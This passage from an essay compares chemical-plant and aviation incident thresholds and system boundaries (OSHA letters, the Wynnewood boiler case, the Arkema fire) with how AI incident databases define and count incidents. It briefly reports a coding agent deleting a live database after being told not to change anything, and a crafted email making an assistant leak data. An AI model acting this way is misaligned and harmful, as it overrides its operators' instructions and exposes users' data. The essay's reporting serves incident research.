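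Because of the word "reasonably", the employer has to judge whether a harmless event could have become a catastrophe, much as aviation investigators ask whether an incident could credibly have become an accident. But here the person who decides works for the company that would have to carry out the investigation. Paragraph (m) doesn't require the employer to send the report to the government.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies (CSB, *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, 2026). Its reporting rule, 40 CFR Part 1604, applies after actual harm (CSB, *Accidental Release Reporting*, 2020). An owner or operator must report an accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. An injury is serious if it leads to hospital admission, and property damage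 is substantial if it reaches $1 million.

Companies have eight hours to report. The board had proposed four, according to NASP's *CSB Approves New Rule on Accidental Release Reporting*. The first report needs only contact details and a few basic facts, which the board uses to decide whether the case is its responsibility and whether to send a team.

The rule was still in use at the start of 2026. The CSB added eight releases to its public list, which then ran to 31 December 2025 (Coyle, 2026, *CSB Updates Accidental Release Reporting Data*). The board was still operating in November 2026, when it published a safety video on isolating equipment remotely.

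Under the two rules, if a tank nearly ruptures but hurts nobody and damages nothing, the employer may have to investigate thoroughly but has no duty to tell the Chemical Safety Board. Outsiders, including other plants with the same kind of tank, may never hear of it.

### Does AI have a threshold quantity?

Chemical plants differ most clearly from aviation in how they classify events that harm nobody. After a near collision between two airliners, investigators must judge how probable an accident was. API classifies a release by how hazardous the material is and how much of it escaped, both of which people can measure. If 800 kg of propane escapes and the wind carries it away, the event still goes in API's top tier, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a spark.

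The method is limited because staff often have to calculate the amount released from pressures and tank levels, and because the same amount is more dangerous beside a furnace than in a field. But two engineers with the same data should reach the same tier. With a similar measure, an AI incident database could classify a serious event before anyone was hurt.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can't help anyone rank AI incidents by severity, because it is the same whether the model misspells a customer's name or deletes a company's database. Developers can count or estimate it, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Used this way, training compute is comparable to the amount of propane stored at a site, which determines the site's duties under the Seveso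 directive, rather than to the amount that escapes.

The danger per unit of training compute also changes over time, whereas a kilogram of chlorine is as toxic as it was when the directive came into force. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and a user can make a finished model more dangerous by giving it new tools or permissions, without adding to its training compute.

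Capability ratings are closer to a measure of hazard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, uses the levels "High" and "Critical" for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. These levels resemble the chemical classes "toxic if inhaled" and "fatal if inhaled", but testers can't yet assign them as reliably. API names standard laboratory methods for measuring a liquid's flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, whereas the result of a capability test depends on the prompts, tools and time that testers give the model. A better test can therefore raise the rating of a model that hasn't changed.

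Even if testers solved this problem and a capability rating could identify the right row in API's table, the incident database would still need a measure of quantity to replace kilograms. For a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, file size is a poor measure because half the file may be useless to the thief, while a complete copy provides all the model's abilities and can be copied again. For an agent that exceeds its permissions, an investigator could count its unauthorised actions or the hours before somebody stopped it, but one command can destroy a database while a thousand others may only read harmless files. Chemists and toxicologists have established how much danger each extra kilogram of a known substance adds, but nobody has done this for each extra action or hour.

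Some of the other chemical measures don't need such a quantity. The European thresholds for deaths, property damage and person-hours without electricity would work equally well for harm caused by an AI system, but they can't identify near misses. The closest model for those is Tier 3. An AI company could count how often a safeguard had to stop an agent and how often the safeguard failed. Those counts would help the company track its own systems over time, but comparisons between companies would be unreliable, because a company with more safeguards, or more sensitive ones, would record more near misses. API reserves Tier 3 for companies' internal use for the same reason.

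## Where does the system end: do a power supply and a control tower count?

Anyone who counts a plant's releases or an airline's incidents has already decided what belongs to the plant or the flight. A tank of chlorine and an aircraft obviously belong, but it is less obvious whether the plant's electricity supply or the control tower that guides the aircraft does. The tank and the aircraft depend on this supporting infrastructure for their safety, but it isn't itself the source of danger. Chemical companies and their regulators have argued about where to draw this system boundary since the early 1990s. European aviation regulators mostly handle the same problem by listing services one by one.

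### What US law calls a process

The US workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals applies to a "process" that involves enough of such a chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, created the standard in a 1992 notice, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. The standard's stated purpose is to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences.

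29 CFR 1910.119(b) (eCFR) defines a process as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, such as using, storing, making or handling it, or moving it around the site. Several vessels count as a single process if they are interconnected, or if they are separate but located where a highly hazardous chemical "could be involved in a potential release".

The second sentence matters because the standard applies only above a threshold, which for flammable liquids and gases is 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg). Suppose a plant has two tanks, each holding 3,000 kg of propane that it uses as a raw material. Neither tank reaches the threshold alone. If a pipe joins them, they form one process with 6,000 kg, and the standard applies to both. The same is true if no pipe joins them but an explosion at one would affect the other. If the tanks are unconnected and far apart, the standard applies to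 neither.

Ownership also limits the sum. The threshold for flammables refers to material "on site in one location", which OSHA (2007) interprets as adjoining areas under the control of one employer or a group of affiliated employers. On this reading, a plant doesn't count an unrelated company's tank, even if it is just across the fence.

It is still unclear whether equipment that contains no hazardous chemical counts as part of the system. The standard doesn't define "vessel", and its definition of a process doesn't mention steam, electricity or the compressed air that operates many of a plant's instruments and valves.

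### The argument over steam, power and air

American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, soon asked OSHA about one such utility, a steam or cooling-water system that served a covered process. The company had concluded from its process hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong, that a failure of the system would not harm the process. OSHA (1994) replied that the company still had to address the system in the analysis, because a later modification to the process could change how the utility affected it. If the system served several covered processes, the company had to consider it for each one.

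In the same letter, OSHA applied the standard's maintenance rules to a vessel's liquid-level controls and alarms, but not to a pH meter that staff used only to check product quality. Both were attached to the vessel, but the pH meter had no effect on safety.

In June 1994 Union Carbide asked OSHA what "interconnection" meant for steam and electricity. OSHA (1995) answered that utilities are part of the process where they can affect a release of the chemical, and noted that losses of instrument air, heating, cooling and electricity had been a major cause of chemical process upsets. OSHA said a utility remains part of the process until a failure in it can no longer affect a potential release, or until it "leaves the control of the employer".

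The petroleum industry's trade association, API, wanted this letter withdrawn. In 2004 it argued that utilities contain no highly hazardous chemicals and can't cause a catastrophe by themselves. It accepted that they can affect a covered process, but said employers only had to consider utility failures in the hazard analysis, not treat the utilities as part of the process. It also said industry standards already covered their safe operation and maintenance.

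A company that includes a cooling-water pump only in its hazard analysis has to consider what happens when the pump stops. If the pump is part of the covered process, the company may also have to inspect and test it, train people to operate it, write procedures for it and review every change to it, all as the standard requires.

OSHA (2008) took more than three and a half years to reply. It agreed that utilities don't normally contain highly hazardous chemicals, that employers must address their failure in the hazard analysis, and even that the boundaries of a covered process are based on the equipment that contains the chemicals. It did not agree that utilities are always outside. They are part of the process, OSHA wrote, when an employer uses them to prevent, control or limit a catastrophic release. It named four kinds of parts that matter for this:

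- parts whose failure could lead directly to a release, such as a flexible hose or a pump seal;
- parts whose failure creates the conditions for one, such as a utility, the control software or the lubricating-oil system of a large compressor;
- safety devices, such as relief valves and gas detectors;
- equipment that limits the damage, such as sprinklers and evacuation alarms.

Basing the boundary on equipment that contains the chemical is somewhat inconsistent with including an evacuation alarm. One way to reconcile the two is to use the chemical to decide whether a covered process exists, and then to include whatever keeps the chemical under control. In 1995 OSHA applied "all of the provisions" of the standard to such utilities, but in 2008 it softened this, writing that "relevant elements" could apply, depending on the circumstances. It still refused to withdraw the earlier letter, which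 it considered an accurate account of its policy.

API also argued that OSHA's specialised standard for generating and distributing electric power displaced the chemical one. OSHA replied that both apply, because following the electrical standard alone would not adequately prevent a chemical release or limit its effects.

These letters have limited legal force, since OSHA can use them to explain the standard but not to add obligations. They are still part of its enforcement practice. OSHA's *Process Safety Management (PSM) of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), a directive that replaced its older enforcement guidance, cites the interpretation letters when answering questions about the standard.

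### When the backup shares a cable

In an example from OSHA's 2008 letter, an employer finds that its process needs electricity to operate safely, so it relies on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to take over when the mains fails. If the UPS can do this reliably, a mains failure won't affect a release, and the employer can argue that the mains is no longer part of the covered process.

But if the mains and the UPS supply the equipment through the same on-site distribution system, an explosion that wrecks this system cuts off both. OSHA wrote that the UPS would not be a credible safeguard in that case. The mains then stays inside the boundary, since its failure can still contribute to a release.

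Suppose the engineers now lay separate cables for the UPS, along a route that the same explosion wouldn't reach. The employer then has a much better case for leaving the mains outside the system boundary, though OSHA expects it to be able to demonstrate why. The UPS and its cables fall inside the boundary, because the employer must meet the standard's requirements for designing, operating and maintaining any safeguard it relies on.

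In August 2017 a chemical plant at Crosby, Texas, lost all its backups to one cause. The plant belonged to Arkema, a global manufacturer, and made organic peroxides, unstable chemicals that give off heat as they break down. Above a certain temperature they break down faster than the heat can escape, and they can catch fire. CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) describes seven refrigerated warehouses, which Arkema kept between about −29 °C and −18 °C, with four layers of protection:

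- each warehouse had at least one spare refrigeration system;
- two diesel generators could supply the warehouses if the mains failed;
- workers could cool a warehouse with liquid nitrogen, without electricity;
- they could move the peroxides into refrigerated lorry trailers, which ran on their own fuel.

Flooding from Hurricane Harvey affected all of these, although they look independent on paper. The water was more than five feet deep in places, and it reached the main transformers at about two in the morning on 28 August. The generators started automatically, but the rising water forced workers to turn them off. It also covered the nitrogen pipes. Workers had been moving the peroxides since the day before and got about 10,500 containers into nine trailers, but the flood disabled the forklifts and tractor units. Three trailers never reached high ground, and water got into their fuel tanks.

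Rescuers took the crew off the site on 29 August, and the authorities evacuated the area within 1.5 miles. One trailer caught fire on 31 August, and 21 people sought medical help after exposure to the fumes. Two more trailers burned the next day. On 3 September emergency responders deliberately burned the other six because nobody could safely unload them. About 160 tonnes of peroxides burned in total, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

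The gap in the legal boundary here concerned reactive chemicals, not the power supply. Arkema did not consider its seven cold warehouses covered by the OSHA standard or by a parallel Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that protects the public. It did treat its manufacturing process and one other storage building as covered by the OSHA standard. The EPA rule's list contains no chemicals chosen for their reactivity. CSB thinks Arkema might have discovered the danger of flooding if the EPA rule had covered such chemicals and the company had been required to study the off-site effects of a release.

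This is possible, but the evidence is mixed. Arkema voluntarily applied its process safety programme to the whole site, and in 2013 a team did a hazard analysis of the cold warehouses. The team considered a loss of power and a failure of refrigeration, as OSHA requires, and listed the backups. It recorded no risk of flooding, although a federal map had placed the site in a flood plain since 2007. Long-serving staff could not remember more than two feet of water, and one of the two warehouse generators stood about two feet above the ground. The flood exceeded the level that planners expect once in 500 years, and CSB concludes that following the industry guidance of the time would probably not have prevented the fires. So Arkema had already done much of what legal coverage would have required for the warehouses and their backups, but nobody had considered what could disable all the backups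 at once.

### The boiler at Wynnewood

OSHA's letters and the Arkema fire concern utilities whose failure can let a chemical escape. The leading court case instead concerns a utility that itself exploded, a steam boiler that killed two employees at a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma. In September 2012, workers were restarting the boiler after a maintenance shutdown when too much natural gas entered its firebox, and it exploded. OSHA cited the refinery for twelve violations, eleven of which involved the boiler and relied on the chemical standard.

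Neither side claimed that the boiler contained a highly hazardous chemical. OSHA exempts hydrocarbon fuel that a workplace only burns, unless the fuel is part of a process containing another covered chemical. Whether the boiler was covered therefore depended on its relation to the rest of the refinery. Pipes carried its steam to a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products and held more than enough flammable material to count as a covered process. Other pipes brought gas from that unit back to the boiler as fuel. The boiler was also linked to a second covered unit.

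In *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining* (2020), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the refinery's boiler was part of the covered process. The refinery had argued that a vessel without any hazardous chemical cannot be part of a process, and had cited the preamble that OSHA published with the standard in 1992. The majority found no such condition in the text. It defines a process as "any activity involving" a hazardous chemical, which the majority considered broad enough to include vessels that don't contain one. Because they found the text clear, the judges in the majority refused to consider the preamble.

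The refinery also argued that a connected vessel counts only if it poses a risk of a catastrophic release. The definition's second sentence mentions "vessels which are interconnected" and then "separate vessels which are located" so that a chemical could be involved in a release, and the refinery read the condition about a release as applying to both groups. The majority applied it only to the second group, because "separate vessels which are located" makes no sense without the words that follow. OSHA therefore had to prove only the connection for connected vessels.

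The dissenting judge, Robert Bacharach, did consider the preamble, where OSHA explained that it had added the second sentence to clarify when companies should add together the chemicals in connected or nearby vessels, as with the two propane tanks. On this view, the sentence does not apply to a boiler that has no chemical to add to the total. OSHA's own representative had also testified that the sentence applies to a vessel only if it contains a hazardous chemical.

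Bacharach accepted that equipment without hazardous chemicals, including utilities, can count under the first sentence if the company uses it in a covered activity. He cited an earlier case in which a pressurisation unit at another refinery counted because it was integral to handling the chemicals. But the commission that reviewed OSHA's citations had relied only on the second sentence, so he would have set aside the eleven violations. All three judges therefore agreed that a boiler can be part of a chemical process. They disagreed on whether OSHA could prove this by showing that pipes connect the two or had to show what the boiler does for the process.

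The decision leaves open how far a connection extends, which matters because pipes link almost everything in a refinery, directly or indirectly. The commission had accepted an indirect physical link through pipework. The refinery disputed this only in its second brief to the appeals court, which was too late, so the judges upheld the point without examining it. According to *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Interpretations on Scope of PSM Standard*, an analysis by the US law firm Beveridge & Diamond, a good deal of pipe and equipment lay between the boiler and the last unit that contained hazardous chemicals.

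### The European site and its parts

European law makes such arguments matter less by drawing two boundaries, one inside the other. Article 3 of the Seveso III directive defines an "installation" as a technical unit where people produce, use, handle or store dangerous substances. It covers all the equipment, pipework and machinery "necessary for the operation of that installation", including private railway sidings, docks, unloading quays, jetties and warehouses.

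The larger unit, the "establishment", is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present in one or more installations, including "common or related ...". A steam plant that serves three installations belongs to the establishment even if nobody can say which installation it is part of. The operator is whoever runs or controls the site. Where national law provides for it, the operator can also be whoever holds the decisive economic or technical power over how the site functions, so a company can't necessarily avoid being the operator by hiring a contractor to run the site.

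A boiler like Wynnewood's would be inside the establishment because it stands on the refinery's site and the refinery operates it. It would probably be inside an installation too, as machinery necessary for the operation, but that classification would matter less. The European and OSHA approaches differ most clearly on equipment such as a railway siding. The European definition includes a siding if the installation needs it to operate, whereas the test in OSHA's letters is whether a failure could affect a release.

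The directive also deals with risks that cross an establishment's boundary. A "neighbouring establishment" is one close enough to another to increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. The two remain separate establishments, but regulators can consider the danger between them. The danger from a major accident may also lie outside the establishment where it began. According to CSB's Arkema report, safety reports under the directive have had to cover natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, which no operator controls, since 2012.

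### Control towers, runway lights and ground power

Aviation defines an accident narrowly, by what happens to an aircraft or to people in or near it. If a control tower's radios fail when no aircraft is near, the failure is not an accident.

European airlines, airports and air traffic services must nevertheless report many events of this kind. The European Commission's 2015 list of reportable occurrences has separate annexes for flying the aircraft, its technical condition and maintenance, air navigation services, and airports and ground handling, plus one for simpler aircraft, gliders and balloons.

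The annex on air navigation covers being unable to provide air traffic services, as well as failures of the communication, surveillance, navigation and data-processing services. It also covers misleading information from a support service, staff fatigue, and controller overload that could make the service worse. At airports, staff must report significant deficiencies in lighting, markings or signs, a failure of the emergency alerting system, and a fire service that does not meet the requirements. The section on ground handling includes fuel spills, contaminated fuel and poor de-icing. It also includes faults in tow bars or ground power units, which supply a parked aircraft with electricity, if the faults damage or could damage the aircraft.

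Only some of these entries require a danger to the aircraft. A significant defect in airport equipment is on the list if it "has or could have endangered" an aircraft or the people on board. A failure of the communication service is listed without that condition, so staff can recognise it without working out what might have happened. The American list of serious incidents has the same advantage for aircraft.

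A control tower counts as part of the system. Its power supply counts less directly, because the entries for air navigation list the lost service, not the equipment behind it. If a power cut silences the tower's radios, the reportable event is the communication failure. If a generator takes over at once and every service continues, none of these entries clearly applies, even though the tower has no backup left. In API's scheme for chemical plants, a company would record a demand on a safety system as a Tier 3 event, even if the system worked.

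The Commission divided the list by activity so that people could find the occurrences relevant to their own work. Some events therefore appear more than once. A runway incursion, for example, is on the lists for flight crews, air navigation staff, airport staff and ground handlers. Four reports may arrive about the same vehicle on a runway, and somebody has to recognise that they describe a single event.

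### Connection, function and control

The rules and cases contain three tests for where a system ends. An AI company has to answer similar questions, such as whether the test environment its model runs in is part of the system, but the differences between the answers are easier to see with a boiler.

The connection test asks whether there is a physical link, and it decided the Wynnewood case. The function test asks whether a failure could cause a release, make one worse or hinder the response, as OSHA does in its letters. The control test asks who operates the equipment, and it defines the outer limit of a European establishment. OSHA's 1995 letter combines function and control, since a utility leaves the process when it fails either test. The table applies the tests to four pieces of equipment:

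| Equipment | Connection | Function | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynnewood's boiler | Inside | Inside if a loss of steam could affect a release | Inside |
| pH meter used only for product quality | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Arkema's refrigerated trailers, while empty | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Public electricity grid | Inside | Inside unless the plant has adequate backups | Outside |

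The boiler passes the connection test because of its steam and fuel pipes, if an indirect link counts. An inspector can check this by following the pipes, without estimating any risk. But the test includes the pH meter and excludes the empty trailers, which were Arkema's last protection against a fire.

Under the function test, whether the boiler was part of the process depends on what would have happened in the cracking unit if its steam had stopped. The court didn't need to settle this, and an engineer would have to study the unit, its other sources of steam and its shutdown procedure to find out. Because the test concerns the hazardous chemical, it could have excluded the boiler if the refinery had had enough spare steam, even though a fuel gas explosion in the boiler killed two Wynnewood workers. The test also relies on the employer's own analysis, which can miss things even when a competent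 team does it, as Arkema's did.

The boiler passes the control test because the refinery owned and ran it. If an outside company had made the steam next door and sold it to the refinery through the same pipe, the boiler would have been outside the refinery's process under OSHA's 1995 letter. This is reasonable for assigning duties, since a refinery can't inspect equipment that belongs to someone else. But it is a poor guide to causes, because losing steam has the same effect on a cracking unit whoever owns the boiler.

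### Duties and counts need different boundaries

OSHA and the refineries disagreed about which equipment a company has to analyse, maintain and write procedures for. A database needs a boundary to decide which events to record, and that boundary can differ from the one that sets a company's duties.

In 2004, API argued that the OSHA standard did not cover steam and nitrogen systems. Yet its later reporting guide includes unplanned releases of steam and nitrogen in its definition of loss of containment. These positions are consistent because a company can record a burst steam pipe without managing the whole steam system as if it contained chlorine. Under the guide's definition, the Wynnewood explosion would almost certainly be a Tier 1 event because it killed two employees, even if the refinery had won its case.

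Drawing the boundary of safety duties too widely wastes money and attention. ACHR News' *Federal Court Affirms OSHA's Broad Interpretation of Process Safety Management Standard* (2020), a trade magazine article, warns owners that each connection may now bring obligations such as hazard analyses, safety reviews before start-up, maintenance programmes and operating procedures. An engineer who spends a week documenting a harmless water pipe has a week less to work on a reactor. Other workplace rules may still apply to a utility that is left out. But OSHA gave the best argument for a fairly wide boundary in its reply about electricity, which was that those rules may protect people from the utility but not from the chemical release that follows its failure.

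A counting boundary that is too wide makes the totals hard to interpret. Suppose two refineries have identical cracking units, but one makes its own steam and the other buys it. If the count includes steam leaks, the first refinery will probably report more events, even though it handles hazardous chemicals just as well. Dividing by hours worked partly corrects for this, but only if the hours include the boiler staff. A wide boundary also adds minor events that somebody has to read, and events reported by several parties may be counted more than once.

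Changes in control also cause a problem for counts. Wynnewood's refinery had broken the same standard under its previous owner, so OSHA wanted to treat some of the new violations as repeat violations, which carry higher penalties. The commission refused, and the Tenth Circuit upheld its decision. The business, products and jobs were the same, but executives of the new parent company had taken over the decisions about safety. The ruling may be fair to the new owner, but a database that files events only under the company's name would split the plant's history in the same way, even though the equipment and many of the managers had stayed.

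Users can correct a count that is too broad more easily than one that is too narrow, provided each record identifies which equipment failed first, which service was lost, who controlled that service and whether its loss affected the hazardous system. An analyst who wants only chemical releases can then exclude steam leaks, and one who studies power failures can find cases in which a backup generator started in time. If operators never had to report such cases, neither analyst can recover them.

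## How do AI incident databases define and count incidents?

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which the database's editors follow, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which "an AI system is implicated". In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, McGregor explained that the database uses the word "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" don't describe events. Aviation has less need for such a broad word, and ICAO excludes assaults from its definition of an accident.

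### Why "alleged" and "implicated"?

The editors write "alleged" because they collect public claims and don't investigate them. If a family sues a chatbot company over a death, the database can record the case before any court rules, with a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title. Editors state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has formally found one, but a settlement without an admission is not enough. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, as can happen with a supposed deepfake, they may remove the incident.

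Editors decide whether an AI system is "implicated" in a harm by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause or have malfunctioned, so a deepfake scam counts even if the software worked as designed. But if a company's AI project exposes staff data through badly set access controls, the editors leave it out, because AI was only the purpose of the project. Editors sometimes can't apply the test with confidence, because they have to judge something that didn't happen.

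The AI Incident Database counts a near harm as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this rule, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. API would record that shutdown as a Tier 3 event because a safety system had to act. The AI Incident Database therefore leaves out most of the cases that would show how often built-in safeguards are needed, though outsiders would rarely hear of them anyway.

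### Issues, variants and a checkpoint

By late 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue was full of reports that didn't qualify as incidents. One was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could press charges. Another described research in which small changes to street signs fooled image recognition. Neither case had yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) therefore proposed a second tier for "issues", alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected".

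The two tiers, incidents and issues, are based partly on the CVE list of software flaws and partly on aviation's split between accidents and incidents. The comparison with aviation is loose, because aviation's lower tier consists of events that took place, such as a cockpit fire that the crew put out, whereas an issue may be only a risk, which aviation would call a hazard. But a lower tier can still help AI reporting if a law punishes companies for failing to disclose incidents, because a company can report an event before it is classified, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties.

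The editors' hardest example was facial recognition at checkpoints. They had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using such systems on Palestinians, but none identified a person whom the software had mistaken for someone else. The editors could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and equal treatment. But someone could object that the human guards would still harm Palestinians without the software, so the case might fail the causation test. The editors could add the case to the database as an issue without settling that question.

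If the software then misidentified people every day, giving each case its own incident number would soon overwhelm the editors, who review reports by hand. McGregor and colleagues proposed recording the first case as an incident and later ones as "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. A variant adds a suffix to the original number, so AIID:72.3 would be variant 3 of incident 72. McGregor and colleagues explained in a blog post that the editors also wanted collections of variants to serve as test data, so that a developer could check whether a new model still fails on the inputs that caused harm before.

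### What the editors have learned since

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written when the database held more than 750 incidents, describes cases that still don't fit its definition of an incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some of the children went into foster care. The database records the whole affair as one incident, although it could have counted each family separately.

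Another incident concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. The editors recorded it as a harm to society, though it is hard to identify anyone it injured. Aviation investigators rarely face this problem because physical injuries have identifiable victims.

Paeth and colleagues also expect some facts to stay unknown whatever the reporting rules, because companies may keep too few logs or lose them. Mandatory reporting would therefore reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it.

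The current guide has loosened the definition of a variant to require only "substantially similar" causes. If the AI system in either event is unknown, however, editors should usually link the two as related incidents instead. They may also give a repeated failure its own incident number if a different place, victim or official response makes it worth finding separately. For a coordinated campaign, such as a series of deepfakes, they may record both the campaign and individual events within it. These rules make particular cases easier to find, but the number of incidents now depends partly on what editors think readers will want to find.

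In 2024 the editors planned to align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". The guide of October 2026 still uses "issue".

### The OECD's automated monitor

According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event is an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health;
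- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) classifies an event that "could plausibly lead" to harm as a hazard. It also drafts definitions of a "serious AI incident" and an "AI disaster" for events that cause actual harm.

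Software applies the two main definitions to the news. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

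The monitor classifies an event by a vote among the articles about it, so the way journalists write about the event can change its class. If one of three articles describes an injury and the other two discuss what might happen next, the monitor may classify the event as a hazard.

The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

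### Controversies and agents

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope. AIAAIC describes it as a record of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, so software that isn't considered AI can qualify. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which requires a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Under this definition, a failure that a company keeps secret is not an incident, even if it hurts many people. Publicity also limits what the other databases can find, but they don't make it part of the definition.

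*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and much narrower database of 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and permissions instead of only answering questions. The collection runs to 5 September 2026. Each record must have a source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The curator must also fill in how independently the agent worked, what tools it had, what set off the failure, whether a person or the agent acted, and what happened to any safeguard, though any of these answers can be "unknown".

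These fields could help an engineer much more than a summary of a news story, but requiring them doesn't guarantee that there will be evidence to fill them in. Kumar and colleagues left safeguards, the tools' access rights and financial losses out of their statistics because public sources contained so little information about them.

The registry also separates actual harm from a demonstration that harm is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told not to change anything, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

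Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm, but this share depends on which sources the curator searched. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations or privately reported security flaws. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall even with agents just as dangerous as before.

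### Outcomes, lists and judgements again

Aviation classifies events by outcome, by whether they appear on a list, and by a judgement of risk. AI databases mostly use outcomes and judgements, without aviation's precise thresholds.

| Database | What qualifies | What happens to an event without harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm that would probably not have happened without the AI system | Incident if something outside the system prevented the harm, otherwise at most an issue | Human editors |
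| OECD monitor | One of four kinds of harm | Hazard if harm could plausibly follow | Language models |
| AIAAIC Repository | A public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, or a controversy | May qualify as a controversy | Human editors |
| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event or flaw involving a mechanism specific to agents | Recorded, but not as actual harm | A curator and a second reviewer |

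ICAO's outcome test sets a threshold of 48 hours in hospital. The AI Incident Database requires only a consequence that matters beyond the malfunction, which can be as small as a court filing that a lawyer has to correct. A precise threshold would be hard to write for such varied harms, because some, such as lost reputation, have no measure comparable to hours in hospital. Without one, two careful editors may disagree about whether the same event is an incident.

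The guide contains rulings on common cases, which work somewhat like aviation's list of reportable occurrences. A collision involving an automated car is normally an incident. A made-up legal citation becomes one when a lawyer files it in court. A chatbot outage normally isn't one, even if thousands of users complain. But nobody has to report these events to the database, whereas a European pilot must report a listed occurrence within 72 hours.

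Deciding what counts as a near miss takes judgement. The AI Incident Database's test is whether harm was credible, and the OECD's is whether it was plausible. Both tests resemble the first of ICAO's two questions, but neither covers the second, which is how many defences were left. European aviation authorities score an event by the worst outcome it could have had, which neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD does.

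### Who tells the database?

How the databases get reports matters more than how they define incidents. Airlines must notify authorities of accidents, and trained investigators then examine the evidence. No such duty existed for AI, according to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, so the database began with links that two people had collected, and a research assistant searched Google for more. The methodology advises readers to treat the result as a sample of "public incidents". *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AIAAIC Repository also draws mainly on news and trade media. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) says nobody is legally required to disclose incidents to these repositories or to validate the reports they receive. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) told the NIST workshop that a compulsory repository under federal oversight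 would bring in first-hand, validated reports.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters an event must pass to be counted. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes these filters easily, but harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never pass them, because each applicant sees only a rejected loan.

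The supply of reports also depends on a few volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them submitted articles they happened to read.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare press reports with compulsory ones. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. California received at least one collision report every month and as many as 22, while the database had at most 4 incidents a month and none in 54% of months.

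The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to only 0.199. Some of the mismatch probably comes from scope, because the database also covers crashes outside California and Tesla cars under a driver's supervision. The study also compared all collisions, and press coverage may track serious ones more closely. Still, the database would have been almost no use for tracking the monthly number of collisions.

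### How construction changes the count

Mengesha and colleagues also examined how the databases turn reports into entries. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, co-authored both this study and the Californian one, so he is partly examining his own work. At the time, his database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor had 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's total is about ten times as high, although the two probably draw on many of the same news stories.

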